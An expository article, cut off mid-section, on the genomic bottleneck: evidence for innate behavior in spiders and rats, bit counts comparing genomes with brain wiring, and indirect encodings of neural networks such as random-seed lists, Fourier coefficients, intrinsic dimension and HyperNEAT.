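# Genomic bottleneck and indirect encoding experiments: how much innate behavior and motivation a compressed genome can specify

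## A small genome and a large brain

Many animals perform complicated behavior at birth or soon afterward, before they have had time to learn it. Young spiders build webs, and laboratory rats freeze the first time they smell a molecule from fox droppings. The circuits behind such behavior must come largely from the genome, the DNA that an animal inherits. But in an animal with a large brain, the genome holds far less information than a full list of the brain's connections would require. Neuroscientists call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Machine learning researchers have modeled it with a small "genome" of numbers that generates a much larger artificial neural network, and have measured what the large network can do before any training of its own.

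Orb-weaving spiders start building their wheel-shaped webs as soon as they leave the egg sac, and experience seems to change the webs little. Quesada-Hidalgo, Eberhard and Barrantes (2021), in *Complex behavioral plasticity is not reduced in spiderlings with miniature brains*, tested how flexible this ability is by confining *Leucauge argyra* spiderlings, the smallest weighing about 0.1 milligrams, in cylinders 9 to 24 millimeters across. In cramped spaces, adults, which weigh about 80 milligrams, lay fewer radii and fewer loops of sticky thread, set the loops closer together, and fasten more of the radii directly to the wall. The spiderlings made all the same adjustments, no less precisely. These spiders therefore inherit more than a fixed sequence of movements for building webs.

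Those spiderlings came from the wild and had presumably built webs before. In *Heuristic test reveals little effect of learning and maturation*, Rittinger, Rodríguez and Escalante (2024) put spiderlings of one cellar spider species in separate cups soon after hatching. The isolated spiderlings still built their first capture webs. Practice then had little overall effect on how quickly they wrapped prey, although Rittinger and colleagues cite other studies in which experienced spiders built webs that caught more prey.

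The best evidence in rats concerns TMT, a single molecule from fox feces. *The smell of fear* (Rosen, Asok and Chakraborty, 2015) reviews experiments in which laboratory-bred rats and mice froze on their first exposure to TMT, as much as animals that had learned to expect an electric shock. Acrid odors with no link to predators, such as butyric acid, drive rats away without making them freeze much, so unpleasantness alone does not explain the freezing. Sprague-Dawley and Long-Evans rats freeze when exposed to TMT, but Wistar rats do not, and Rosen and colleagues suspect that the strains have inherited differences in smell receptors.

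According to *Large-scale forward genetics screening identifies Trpa1 as a chemosensor*, a study of fear in mice, an innate behavior needs no learning, takes the same form in every member of the species and is inherited through genes. The second criterion is too strict for both cases here, since webs vary with the space available and strains of rat differ. Only the first matters for the experiments with artificial networks, where an ability is innate if it is present before experience could have supplied it and learned if it comes from experience.

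### Networks, learning and encoding

A brain is a network of neurons, cells that signal one another across junctions called synapses. An artificial neural network is a simplified mathematical model of this arrangement. Each artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives from other neurons by a connection weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the sum. The network's behavior depends on its weights. If each of N neurons connects to every neuron, there are N² weights, so doubling the neurons quadruples the weights.

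Engineers usually train such a network by gradient descent. They define a measure of error, calculate whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeat many times. In supervised learning, each example comes with a correct answer, and the error is the distance between that answer and the network's. In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions without correct answers to copy, and a reward signal scores the outcome. Training then makes the actions that earned high scores more likely.

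Animals get their abilities from evolution and learning, which Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, describes as nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution changes genomes over many generations. In the inner loop, learning changes one animal's synapses during its lifetime. The computer models have the same structure, with an outer loop that optimizes the small genome and an inner loop that trains the network the genome generates.

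A genome can specify a network by direct or indirect encoding. A direct encoding has a separate entry for each connection. In an indirect encoding, as *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) defines it, the genome holds a compressed representation, and a process standing in for development expands this into the network. One piece of information then sets many connections. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, compared the two approaches on memory tasks, using networks made of repeated modules. The number of trainable values grew in proportion to task difficulty and to the square of module size when they trained the connections between modules directly, but it hardly grew with difficulty when they trained a small generator of those connections instead.

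### Counting the bits

A real genome can use direct encoding only if it has room to list every connection. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) begins with the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose genome has about 10⁸ base pairs. Each base pair is one of four kinds, so it carries at most 2 bits, or the answers to two yes/no questions, and the whole genome carries at most about 2 × 10⁸ bits. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table recording whether each neuron connects to each other neuron has 302² = 91,204 cells and takes about 9 × 10⁴ bits. The genome has room for more than two thousand such tables. Recording the strength of each connection as well would increase the number of bits only by a small factor. Direct encoding is therefore possible for the worm, and its wiring is in fact much the same from one individual to the next, though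 having room for such a table does not prove that the genome contains one.

The human genome, at about 3 × 10⁹ base pairs, is some thirty times larger than the worm's. The human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 10¹⁰ neurons, over thirty million times as many as the worm. A full yes/no table of the cortex's connections would take 10²⁰ bits. Each neuron connects to a minute fraction of the others, so nearly every entry would be "no", and listing only the connections that exist takes fewer bits. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that even this list needs at least 10¹⁵ bits. They put the human genome at roughly 10⁹ bits, and the shortfall at five to six orders of magnitude.

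Zador had earlier made a similar estimate for the whole brain. It has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 10³ synapses each, which gives at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Picking out one target neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Listing the target of every synapse therefore takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, not counting the strengths of the connections. In *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, De Domenico (2025) labels neurons with 64-bit numbers and arrives at 1.3 × 10¹⁶ bits. Every method makes the human list far larger than the genome.

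| What the specification lists | Bits needed | Bits in the genome | Needed ÷ available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, full yes/no table (Shuvaev and colleagues) | 9 × 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁸ | about 1/2,000 |
| Human cortex, existing connections (Shuvaev and colleagues) | at least 10¹⁵ | about 10⁹ | 10⁵ to 10⁶ |
| Human brain, existing connections (Zador) | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 6 × 10⁹ | about 6 × 10⁵ |
| Human brain, existing connections (De Domenico) | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁹ | about 2 × 10⁶ |
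| Human brain, full yes/no table (De Domenico) | 10²² | 6 × 10⁹ | about 2 × 10¹² |

The shortfall also appears in brains much smaller than a human's. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped a fruit fly's brain and counted 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. At 17 bits per synapse, Zador's method gives about 9 × 10⁸ bits, more than four times what a genome the size of the worm's could hold. The map in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* covers one piece of a mouse's brain, with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. By the same method, that piece alone would need about 9 × 10⁹ bits, more than the entire human genome can hold.

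These genome figures are upper limits, because they assume that every base pair carries its full 2 bits and that all of them describe the brain. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reports an estimate that evolution has preserved at least 11.6 percent of the human genome, about 332 million bases, across mammals. If only those bases mattered, the capacity would fall to under 7 × 10⁸ bits. The true figure may be higher, because the comparison can miss DNA that became useful only recently in one lineage. Much of the functional DNA serves the rest of the body. The Human Protein Atlas' *The human brain proteome* reports that 76 percent of human protein-coding genes are active in the brain, but only 2,197 of 20,162 are more active there than in other tissues. Genes that are active elsewhere can still help wire the brain, so these counts do not yield a corrected capacity,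 but they do indicate that the gap between genome and brain is wider than the raw figures suggest.

The wiring figures, by contrast, overstate how much information the genome needs. They measure the information required to reproduce one particular brain down to the last connection, and no animal has to do that. De Domenico points out that brains with the same genome still differ because of random variation in development and influences from the environment. The genome has to specify only what those brains have in common, which must take less information than an exact copy, though it is hard to say how much less.

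### Zador's thesis

Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, introduced the term "genomic bottleneck" while arguing that most animal behavior comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. He starts with how much data artificial networks need. One system for answering questions about pictures trained on more than 10⁷ labeled examples, and a child asking a question every second would need months without sleep to collect as many. Many researchers concluded that children must rely on unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabeled data. Zador doubts that this is the whole explanation, because many animals have even less time to learn than children do. For example, a colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider is ready to hunt when it hatches.

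He adds an argument from natural selection. Suppose one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth, while a rival starts at 50 percent and needs a month of learning to catch up. If the two are otherwise equal, more of the first species survive to breed, and they breed sooner. Learning is an advantage when it leads to a higher adult level, or when the environment changes too fast for genetic change to keep up. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

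The evidence for this thesis is uneven. Zador's best example in a mammal is deer mice. Different species dig burrows of different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents, so upbringing cannot explain the difference. But no one has measured what share of behavior is innate, and Zador himself calls humans an outlier because they spend so long learning. He also holds that innate mechanisms and learning usually work together. Rat pups, for example, have an innate tendency to form maps of space in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. They form one the first time they explore outside the nest, but they have to learn what each map contains.

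Zador draws lessons for AI from this. Training an artificial network from random weights has to do what evolution and lifetime learning do together in an animal, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as fair a name for it as "supervised learning". He recommends that engineers search for good wiring patterns as well as good weights. His example is the convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image and so does not have to relearn what an object looks like in each place. He also proposes that the bottleneck may itself be useful, since a small genome favors general wiring rules over details that happen to suit one situation. In support, he notes that genomes can grow much larger than ours, as in the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than forty times the size of the human one.

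His case for AI has held up less well than his case about animals. In 2019 he could write that artificial networks did not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, and he doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough to match even a mouse. Networks have since surpassed four-year-olds at both, largely through training on far more data than any child receives. This shows that a genomic bottleneck is not necessary for those abilities, but it has no bearing on the origin of innate animal behavior, such as a spider's web-building.

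### Short rules and large networks

The arithmetic does not rule out a small genome building a large brain, because a short rule can specify many connections. Zador and Shuvaev and colleagues both use the example of neurons on a flat grid that follow one instruction, "connect to your four nearest neighbors". In English the instruction takes 38 characters, or about 300 bits at 8 bits per character. The same instruction produces just under 400 connections on a grid of 100 neurons and about 4 × 10¹⁰ on a grid of 10¹⁰ neurons. An explicit list of the connections in the larger grid would take more than 10¹² bits.

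The gap rules out arbitrary wiring. A genome of G bits can take at most 2^G forms, so if development always turns the same genome into the same network, it can produce at most 2^G networks. A yes/no table of the connections among N neurons can take 2^(N²) forms. When N² is far greater than G, nearly all of these wirings are out of reach, because they have no regularity that would allow a short description. A highly regular network can be within reach at any size.

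Real nervous systems have regularities of this kind. Growing nerve fibers find their targets partly by molecular markers on the surface of other cells, so a rule can refer to types of neuron instead of individual neurons. A yes/no table of connections between the fly's 139,255 neurons would have about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ entries. Biologists sort those neurons into more than 8,400 types, and a table of connections between types would have only about 7 × 10⁷ entries, which would fit in a genome the size of the worm's. The smaller table would not specify which individual neurons connect, so a developing brain would need further rules or would have to leave some of the choice to chance.

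Zador grants that a brain wired as a plain grid would probably not be very interesting. Shuvaev and colleagues likewise argue that rules for repeating modules can explain how parts of the visual system form, but do not by themselves encode how to build a web or why to fear a fox. A specific skill might depend on wiring details that no short rule can capture. Because counting bits cannot show whether it does, Shuvaev and colleagues ran experiments with the genomic bottleneck algorithm, which trains a small network to generate the weights of a large one.

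The answer also matters to a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some people who worry about the goals of future AI systems cite human evolution as a precedent, because it was also an optimization process that produced minds with their own goals. Others reply that evolution and AI training are too different for the comparison to tell us much. Zador notes that learning can change synapses directly, whereas evolution can change the brain's wiring only through the genome. Gradient descent resembles learning in this respect, since it can adjust every weight in an AI system. On this view, training can shape an AI's goals in detail, but evolution could influence human values only through the limited information in the genome and had to leave most of their content to learning. The strength of this reply depends on how much behavior and motivation the genome can specify.

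## How the size of a specification is measured

Counting base pairs gives the capacity of a genome, but not the minimum number of bits needed to specify a particular network. The number of bits in a specification is its description length, which depends on the language used. A million identical weights take up as much room in a plain table as a million unrelated ones, but a language with a command for repetition can specify them in one short line.

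The Kolmogorov complexity of a network is the length of the shortest computer program that prints its weights and then stops. A program for one general-purpose language also runs in another if an interpreter comes with it, so switching languages changes the complexity by no more than the length of an interpreter. This difference hardly matters for a network that needs billions of bits, but it can be much larger than a genome of twenty bits. Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber explain in *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space* that no general method can find the shortest program, because nobody can set a limit on how long it might run. Any program that prints the weights gives an upper bound on the complexity, but a shorter one may exist.

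In 1993, Hinton and van Camp applied description length to network training in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They wanted networks that handle new examples well, and a network with too much information in its weights can just memorize the training examples. They imagined a sender who knows the correct answer to every training example and a receiver who sees only the questions. The sender transmits the weights of a network, then a correction for each answer the network gets wrong. The best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. More precise weights leave fewer corrections to send, but the weights themselves take more bits.

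If the two parties have agreed beforehand that a value has probability p, sending it costs −log₂ p bits. A value with probability 1/4 costs 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 costs 10. Hinton and van Camp let each weight vary within a bell curve of acceptable values and charged only for the precision it needed. If this curve has width σ_Q, and the curve agreed beforehand has the same center and width σ_P, the cost in bits is:

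log₂(σ_P/σ_Q) + (σ_Q²/σ_P² − 1)/(2 ln 2)

A weight that can lie anywhere under the agreed curve takes no bits to specify. One that must lie within a tenth of the curve's width takes about 2.6 bits, and one that must lie within a thousandth takes about 9.2. The sender still has to pick an exact value at random, but the receiver can recover the random choices by rerunning the training, so they do not count toward the total.

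Hinton and van Camp left the architecture out of the description length because the sender and receiver both knew it. They also left out the bits needed to describe the probability distribution used to encode the weights. Their exact calculation worked only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* later gave a version that works for most networks.

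In *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), Schmidhuber used Kolmogorov complexity itself. He described a network's weights by programs in a small general-purpose language and searched through the programs in an order based on both length and running time, so that the search would not get stuck on programs that never finish. On small problems, this quickly found simple networks that generalized very well.

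### What the decoder supplies

A genome of k bits can specify at most 2^k networks with any given decoder, the procedure that turns a genome into a network. The decoder determines which networks those are, and a good decoder can matter more than extra bits.

Suppose a robot has four light sensors in a row and one output neuron. The robot turns left if the neuron's weighted sum of the readings is positive and right if it is negative. Its task is to turn toward a lamp that lights up one sensor at a time, and its genome is the two bits 10. A "ramp" decoder uses the first bit to set the leftmost sensor's weight and the second bit to set the rightmost sensor's weight, with 1 meaning +1 and 0 meaning −1, and spaces the two middle weights evenly between them. A "tiling" decoder converts the bits into the same two weights and repeats the pair across the four sensors.

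| Decoder and conditions | Weights from left to right | Correct turns |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 1, 1/3, −1/3, −1 | 4 of 4 |
| Tiling | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2 of 4 |
| Ramp, with the labels of the middle sensors swapped | 1, −1/3, 1/3, −1 | 2 of 4 |
| Ramp, in a robot with its motors swapped | 1, 1/3, −1/3, −1 | 0 of 4 |

With the tiling decoder, all four possible genomes get two turns right, so evolution would have no basis for selecting one over another. The ramp decoder works because it has a built-in assumption that neighboring sensors need similar weights. It also relies on correct labels for which sensors are neighbors, and on a body and surroundings in which those weights produce the right movement. A decoder could even contain a complete trained network and output it whenever the genome was a single 1. The genome would then be one bit long, and nearly all the information would be in the decoder.

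A count of the genome's parameters leaves all of this out. Shuvaev and colleagues, for example, use the number of parameters in their small network as a stand-in for the information in a genome, but they supply the large network's architecture and the binary labels of its neurons separately. Ten-digit binary labels for a layer of 800 neurons would take 8,000 bits if the digits were arbitrary, but almost none if the labels counted upward. An animal's genome has to encode the molecular markers on its neurons and much of the machinery that decodes it, so a parameter count can understate the size of a model's genome relative to an animal's.

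The size of a specification in bits depends on how many parameters it has and how precisely each is stored. Software commonly stores a parameter as a 32-bit number, but a coarse parameter might need only one bit, and a single number of unlimited precision could encode an entire network in its digits. A compression ratio in parameters equals the ratio in bits only if the genome and the large network store their parameters at the same precision.

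### Networks stored as random seeds

Some very short genomes produce weights with no visible pattern. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan et al., 2017) evolved networks with more than four million weights to play Atari video games from screen pixels. Each generation had about 1,000 networks. The best scorers became parents, and each child copied one parent's weights, with a little random noise added to every weight.

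A computer's "random" numbers come from a fixed procedure, so the same starting number, or seed, always produces the same sequence. Such and colleagues could therefore store a network as a list of seeds, one for the initial weights and one for each later round of noise, and rebuild it by replaying the rounds. Each seed was a 28-bit pointer into a large table of noise. A network made with 100 rounds of noise takes 101 seeds, or about 2,800 bits. Storing four million weights directly at 32 bits each takes 128 million bits, about 45,000 times as many. In the actual experiments, the final networks compressed by factors of 8,000 to 50,000.

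The length of the list of seeds depends on the number of generations, not the size of the network. But the seeds do not make neighboring neurons alike or repeat a useful circuit, and changing one seed slightly replaces a whole round of noise with an unrelated one. The method also cannot compress a network trained another way, because a short list of seeds can reproduce almost no such network.

The shortest possible list is one seed, and in some games this was enough. As a control, Such and colleagues generated networks at random and kept the best, without any evolution. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between moving icebergs to build an igloo, one random network finished the igloo, entered it, and did the same on a harder level. Its median score over 200 new starts was 3,170. DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm at the time, averaged 797 after days of training, although it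 was trained on only a fifth as many frames as the random search used. So a few dozen bits can specify a network of four million weights that plays a video game without training. Much of the information came from outside the seed, including from an architecture designed for images and a search that discarded all the worse seeds. Such and colleagues also suspect that many Atari games are easier than the scores of leading algorithms had suggested.

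*Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights* (2019) reused the seed list and called it an indirect encoding, which fits the definition because one seed affects every connection. Such and colleagues, however, listed indirect encoding among the improvements they had not yet tried. They meant methods that let one gene set several related weights, which is closer to what biologists mean by wiring rules.

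### Weights generated from waves

An encoding can instead build in the assumption that nearby weights are similar. Image files in the JPEG format store a picture as a mixture of waves, from broad to fine, and save space by dropping fine waves that contribute little. Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber treated a table of weights in the same way. For a row of N weights, numbered from 0 to N − 1, the decoder computes weight k from coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on:

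w_k = (1/√N) × (c₀ + 2 Σ c_n cos[πn(k + ½)/N]), summed over n from 1 to N − 1

The coefficient c₀ raises or lowers all the weights together, c₁ tilts the row from one end to the other, and each later coefficient adds a finer wave. The genome contains only the first few coefficients, and the decoder sets the rest to zero. If N is 4 and the only nonzero coefficient is c₁ = 1, the weights are 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, which would steer the robot with four sensors correctly. A small change in a coefficient changes the weights only slightly, which helps a search that improves a genome step by step.

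In *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, the coefficients that specified a network's weights had so few bits that a computer could try every genome in turn. One neuron with six weights was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart, and two one-bit coefficients specified those weights. The search found them on its eighth attempt. The full description took 7 bits, with 2 for the coefficients themselves and 5 to record how many neurons and coefficients there were. This total omits the wave formula that turns coefficients into weights and the range of values the coefficients could take.

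In *A Frequency-Domain Encoding for Neuroevolution*, Koutník, Schmidhuber and Gomez (2012) moved on to a simulated octopus arm with ten compartments, each with three muscles. Twenty coefficients could generate a successful set of the controller's 3,680 weights, a compression ratio of 184 to 1. Evolving coefficients produced a good score after 455 trials, while evolving the weights directly took more than eleven times as many. The same coefficients could generate controllers for longer or shorter arms, since the decoder can produce a weight table of any size.

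These results depended heavily on what information about the arm the researchers built into the decoder. They arranged the coefficients in a four-dimensional array, which put the weights for adjacent compartments and for corresponding muscles next to each other. When they used a flat table instead, 80 coefficients were too few to reach the same score on average, but 160 were enough. Knowledge of the arm's anatomy therefore replaced at least 60 coefficients. More elaborate layouts did not always help. In a smaller controller with 728 weights, a three-dimensional layout removed the advantage the flat table had given.

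In the best-known use of the method, *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based TORCS* (2013), Koutnik, Cuccu and colleagues evolved a network with over a million weights to drive in a racing simulator using only images from the driver's point of view. According to cybertronai's *torcs-vision-evolution*, an unofficial small-scale reconstruction, the original genome had a few hundred coefficients, which would make the compression ratio several thousand to one. The reconstruction uses a much simpler track and generates 4,129 weights from 289 numbers. Searching the compressed genome took four generations to produce a network that could drive, while searching for all the weights directly took three, so compression did not speed up learning on that easy task.

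Later work also makes the million weights look less impressive, because the original network evidently owed much of its size to the number of pixels coming in. Koutník, Schmidhuber and Gomez evolved a separate network that reduced each image to a short list of features, which allowed an extremely small controller to drive the car. The whole system was larger than this controller, since the image network has weights of its own. *Training and Generating Neural Networks in Compressed Weight Space* (2021) applied the original encoding to LSTMs, networks with a memory for sequences, and proposed having a second network generate new coefficients as the context changes.

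### Training in a random subspace

Both of these methods evolve a genome. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, used ordinary training to ask how many adjustable numbers a task needs. Suppose a network has D weights. They gave it random starting weights θ₀ and chose d random directions in which the whole set of weights could move. Training adjusted only the distance z to move in each direction:

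θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ is the full list of D weights, z has only d numbers, and P is a fixed table of random numbers with D rows and d columns. Li and colleagues raised d until the network performed at least 90 percent as well as one with every weight free to change. They called that value of d the intrinsic dimension.

One of their examples shows why it can be far below D. Take 1,000 numbers in ten groups of 100, and require the first group to add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. Only ten conditions have to hold, and the numbers can otherwise vary freely. A random subspace of ten dimensions is enough to find a solution. For real networks, Li and colleagues had to measure the dimension by experiment:

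| Task | Weights in the network | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 562 | 4 |
| Recognizing handwritten digits, convolutional network | 44,426 | 290 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | 166,673 | 700 |
| Recognizing handwritten digits, fully connected network | 199,210 | 750 |
| Digits with shuffled pixels, convolutional network | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| Playing the video game Pong | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
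| Memorizing random labels for digits | 959,610 | 190,000 |

The fully connected digit network fits into 750 numbers and two random seeds, about 3.2 kilobytes instead of 793. Its decoder is a table of about 149 million random numbers, which the computer can regenerate from one of the seeds. As with the Atari networks, the compact description does not require any pattern in the weights.

Shuffling the pixels in the same way for every image showed how much the convolutional architecture had contributed. The design of a convolutional network relies on nearby pixels being related, and when shuffling separated them, its intrinsic dimension rose from 290 to 1,400. The fully connected network does not rely on how pixels are arranged, and its intrinsic dimension stayed at 750.

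Random labels have no pattern to discover, so the network had to memorize them, and the dimension rose to 190,000. This case also shows that storing the parameters can take far more bits than the information they encode. A random choice among ten digits carries about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 labels hold roughly 166,000 bits. At 32 bits each, 190,000 parameters take up about 6 million bits, more than thirty times as many.

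The measured dimension also depends on the 90 percent threshold. Li and colleagues found that fully matching a well-tuned network could take nearly as many dimensions as the network had weights. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) formally define intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane is certain to meet the set of solutions. Under this strict definition, a set of solutions confined to a bounded region always has the highest possible dimension, because any lower-dimensional plane might miss it, as a random line can miss a ball. They suggest allowing a small chance of failure or accepting near-solutions, which makes the result depend partly on the tolerance chosen. Some tasks still need very few dimensions. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026),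 two kinds of network for solving physics equations reached the same final error with ten random directions as with all their weights free, though they took longer.

### Short, regular and simple

A high compression ratio shows only that the description is short for the decoder in question, not that the structure is regular or the behavior simple. The seed lists, for example, are short, but the weights they produce have no useful regularity. Conversely, the striped weights 1, −1, 1, −1 are regular, but a genome that lists only the broadest waves cannot produce them because they need the finest wave.

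A large network does not imply a complicated behavior. Li and colleagues trained 20 fully connected networks to classify digits. The number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Most of the extra weights added more ways to reach the same result. Researchers can therefore raise a compression ratio by starting from a needlessly large network, without making it more capable.

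A larger network can even have a shorter description than a smaller one. In one task in *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, a simulated agent sees a signal at the start of a corridor and has to remember it until the end, where it must turn in the direction the signal indicated. A network of four neurons with 12 bits of coefficients succeeded only in a corridor of length 5. A network of seven neurons needed just 10 bits and also succeeded at lengths 50 and 1,000.

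A fair test of a compressed genome compares it with a small, directly trained network that has about as many adjustable parameters. Li and colleagues made this comparison on digit recognition, testing a large network trained in a random subspace against 1,000 small fully connected networks. At most levels of accuracy, the large network needed fewer adjustable parameters than the best small network. The advantage was smaller with convolutional networks, and some small ones were about as accurate for the same number of adjustable parameters.

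## Weights generated from geometry: CPPNs and HyperNEAT

A decoder that builds weights from waves has a fixed main assumption, that nearby weights should be similar. In other indirect encodings, the pattern itself evolves. Their genomes hold rules or functions that can produce symmetry, repetition or gradual change, and selection keeps whichever of these improve performance on the task.

Early indirect encodings imitated grammar and growth. Kitano (1990), in *Designing Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms with Graph Generation System*, evolved rewriting rules that each replace one symbol with a two-by-two block of symbols. Repeated rewriting expands a single symbol into a 2 × 2 table, then 4 × 4, then 8 × 8, and the last round turns the symbols into ones and zeros that record which neurons connect. A rule that applies in several places produces the same wiring in each. Kitano's genomes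 specified only which connections exist, and ordinary training then set the weights.

In *Neural Network Synthesis Using Cellular Encoding and the Genetic Algorithm*, Gruau (1994) used a program for cell division as the genome. Development starts with one cell, and instructions make cells divide, change a connection or stop. Another instruction sends a cell back to the start of the program, so a short genome can build the same structure repeatedly. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, groups cellular encoding with other methods that reuse genes during simulated development, an approach that neural developmental programs have since revived.

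In 2007 Kenneth Stanley proposed an encoding that does not simulate growth. A cell in an embryo cannot detect its position directly, so the embryo sets up chemical gradients, and the cell's fate depends on the concentrations around it. In some insects, for example, a segment at the front grows antennae and one at the rear grows a stinger. A computer can instead give each part its coordinates. Stanley's genome is a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, a small network that takes coordinates as input and outputs a property of whatever lies at that point. For example, a CPPN can draw a picture by taking the coordinates of each pixel in turn and outputting its color.

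Unlike an ordinary neural network, a CPPN can apply a different function at each node. A Gaussian (a bell curve) is the same on both sides of its center, so it produces symmetry, while a sine wave produces repetition. The output of one node feeds into others, so these patterns combine. For example, passing a sine wave into a Gaussian gives a row of repeated, symmetric motifs.

### From coordinates to connections

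HyperNEAT, introduced in full by Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci (2009), in *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks*, uses a CPPN to draw connections instead of pictures. The experimenter first places the neurons of the large network at fixed coordinates, a layout that researchers call the substrate. For every pair of neurons that may connect, the program feeds both positions into the CPPN and reads off a weight:

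w = CPPN(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

Here (x₁, y₁) is the position of the neuron that sends the signal and (x₂, y₂) is the position of the neuron that receives it. The four coordinates define a point in a four-dimensional hypercube, hence the "hyper" in HyperNEAT. If the output is close to zero, typically between −0.2 and 0.2, the program leaves the connection out. It rescales the remaining outputs to the allowed range of weights. The program then runs the finished network on the task and assigns the network's score to the CPPN that generated it.

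Suppose that five input neurons lie in a row at x = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, with five output neurons at the same positions in a second row. The CPPN has a single Gaussian node that receives the difference between the two positions:

w = exp(−4(x₁ − x₂)²)

Neurons at the same position get a weight of 1, and neurons 0.5 apart get 0.37. At a distance of 1 the weight is only 0.02, and the threshold removes the connection. Each input therefore connects to the output opposite it and to that output's immediate neighbors. Nothing in the formula refers to the number of neurons, so the same genome can wire a longer or denser row:

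| Neurons in each row | Distance between neighbors | Neighbors reached on each side | Connections kept | Connections possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 13 | 25 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 2 | 39 | 81 |
| 101 | 0.02 | 31 | 5,371 | 10,201 |

The connections span the same distance at every resolution, so a neuron in a dense row receives many more of them. Its total input also grows unless the experimenter scales the weights down.

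The CPPN can produce mirrored wiring by first passing each coordinate through a Gaussian, exp(−x²), which gives 0.37 for both −1 and 1, and 0.78 for both −0.5 and 0.5. If the output is the product of the two values, the connection from −1 to −0.5 has a weight of 0.29, and so does its mirror image from 1 to 0.5, so evolution does not have to discover the two sides separately. Evolution can also break the symmetry slightly. For example, adding 0.1 × x₁ to the output changes the two weights to 0.19 and 0.39, and a threshold of 0.2 would then keep only the connection on the right.

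The CPPNs are evolved by an older algorithm, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which on its own is a direct encoding. *Autonomous Evolution of Topographic Regularities in Artificial Neural Networks* (Gauci and Stanley, 2010) describes three ideas behind NEAT. Evolution starts from minimal networks without hidden nodes, and mutations add nodes and connections over the generations. Each new piece of structure gets a number that offspring inherit along with it, so the program can line up matching genes when it crosses two networks of different shapes. Networks compete mainly with others of similar structure, which gives a new arrangement time to improve before it has to beat the best older ones. HyperNEAT applies these ideas to the CPPN, while the size of the network that performs the task stays fixed.

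### One genome at several resolutions

Stanley and colleagues tested HyperNEAT on a visual task that depends on geometry. The network received a square image containing a small box and a box three times as wide, and it had to mark the center of the larger one. The input and output layers were each 11 × 11 grids of neurons, with 121², or 14,641, possible connections between them. Local wiring like that in the example above is enough for this task, because each output neuron adds up the lit pixels around its position and the total is highest at the center of the larger box.

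Stanley and colleagues then used the same CPPNs, without further evolution, to generate connections for finer grids, up to 55 × 55. At that size there are 3,025 inputs and as many outputs, so 9,150,625 connections are possible. This produced networks with more than eight million connections that still performed the task. The compression ratio is very high, but most of the connections repeat one local motif, and the task didn't become more complicated as the grid grew. In a second task, a simulated robot gathered food, and the coordinates of its sensors and effectors made it easy for a CPPN to relate sensors and effectors that pointed in the same direction.

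Checkers has a similar regularity, because the rules for moving a piece are the same all over the board. With a direct encoding, the ability to recognize an adjacent piece as a possible threat has to evolve separately for each square. Engineers can build the regularity in by hand, as in the earlier program Blondie24, which gave each square block of the board its own hidden neuron. Gauci and Stanley wanted the regularity to evolve instead. They evolved networks to beat one fixed opponent, then tested the winners against variants of that opponent they had never played. The networks that did best against the variants had smooth patterns of connections, while the less general winners had jagged ones. This is a correlation among evolved players, so it does not prove that the smoothness caused the better play.

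### Regular and irregular problems

All of these tasks suit an encoding that favors regular patterns. *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (Clune, Stanley and colleagues, 2011) varied the regularity of three problems to test less suitable tasks as well. It compared HyperNEAT with a version of NEAT that evolves every weight of a fixed network separately, and on one problem also with ordinary NEAT.

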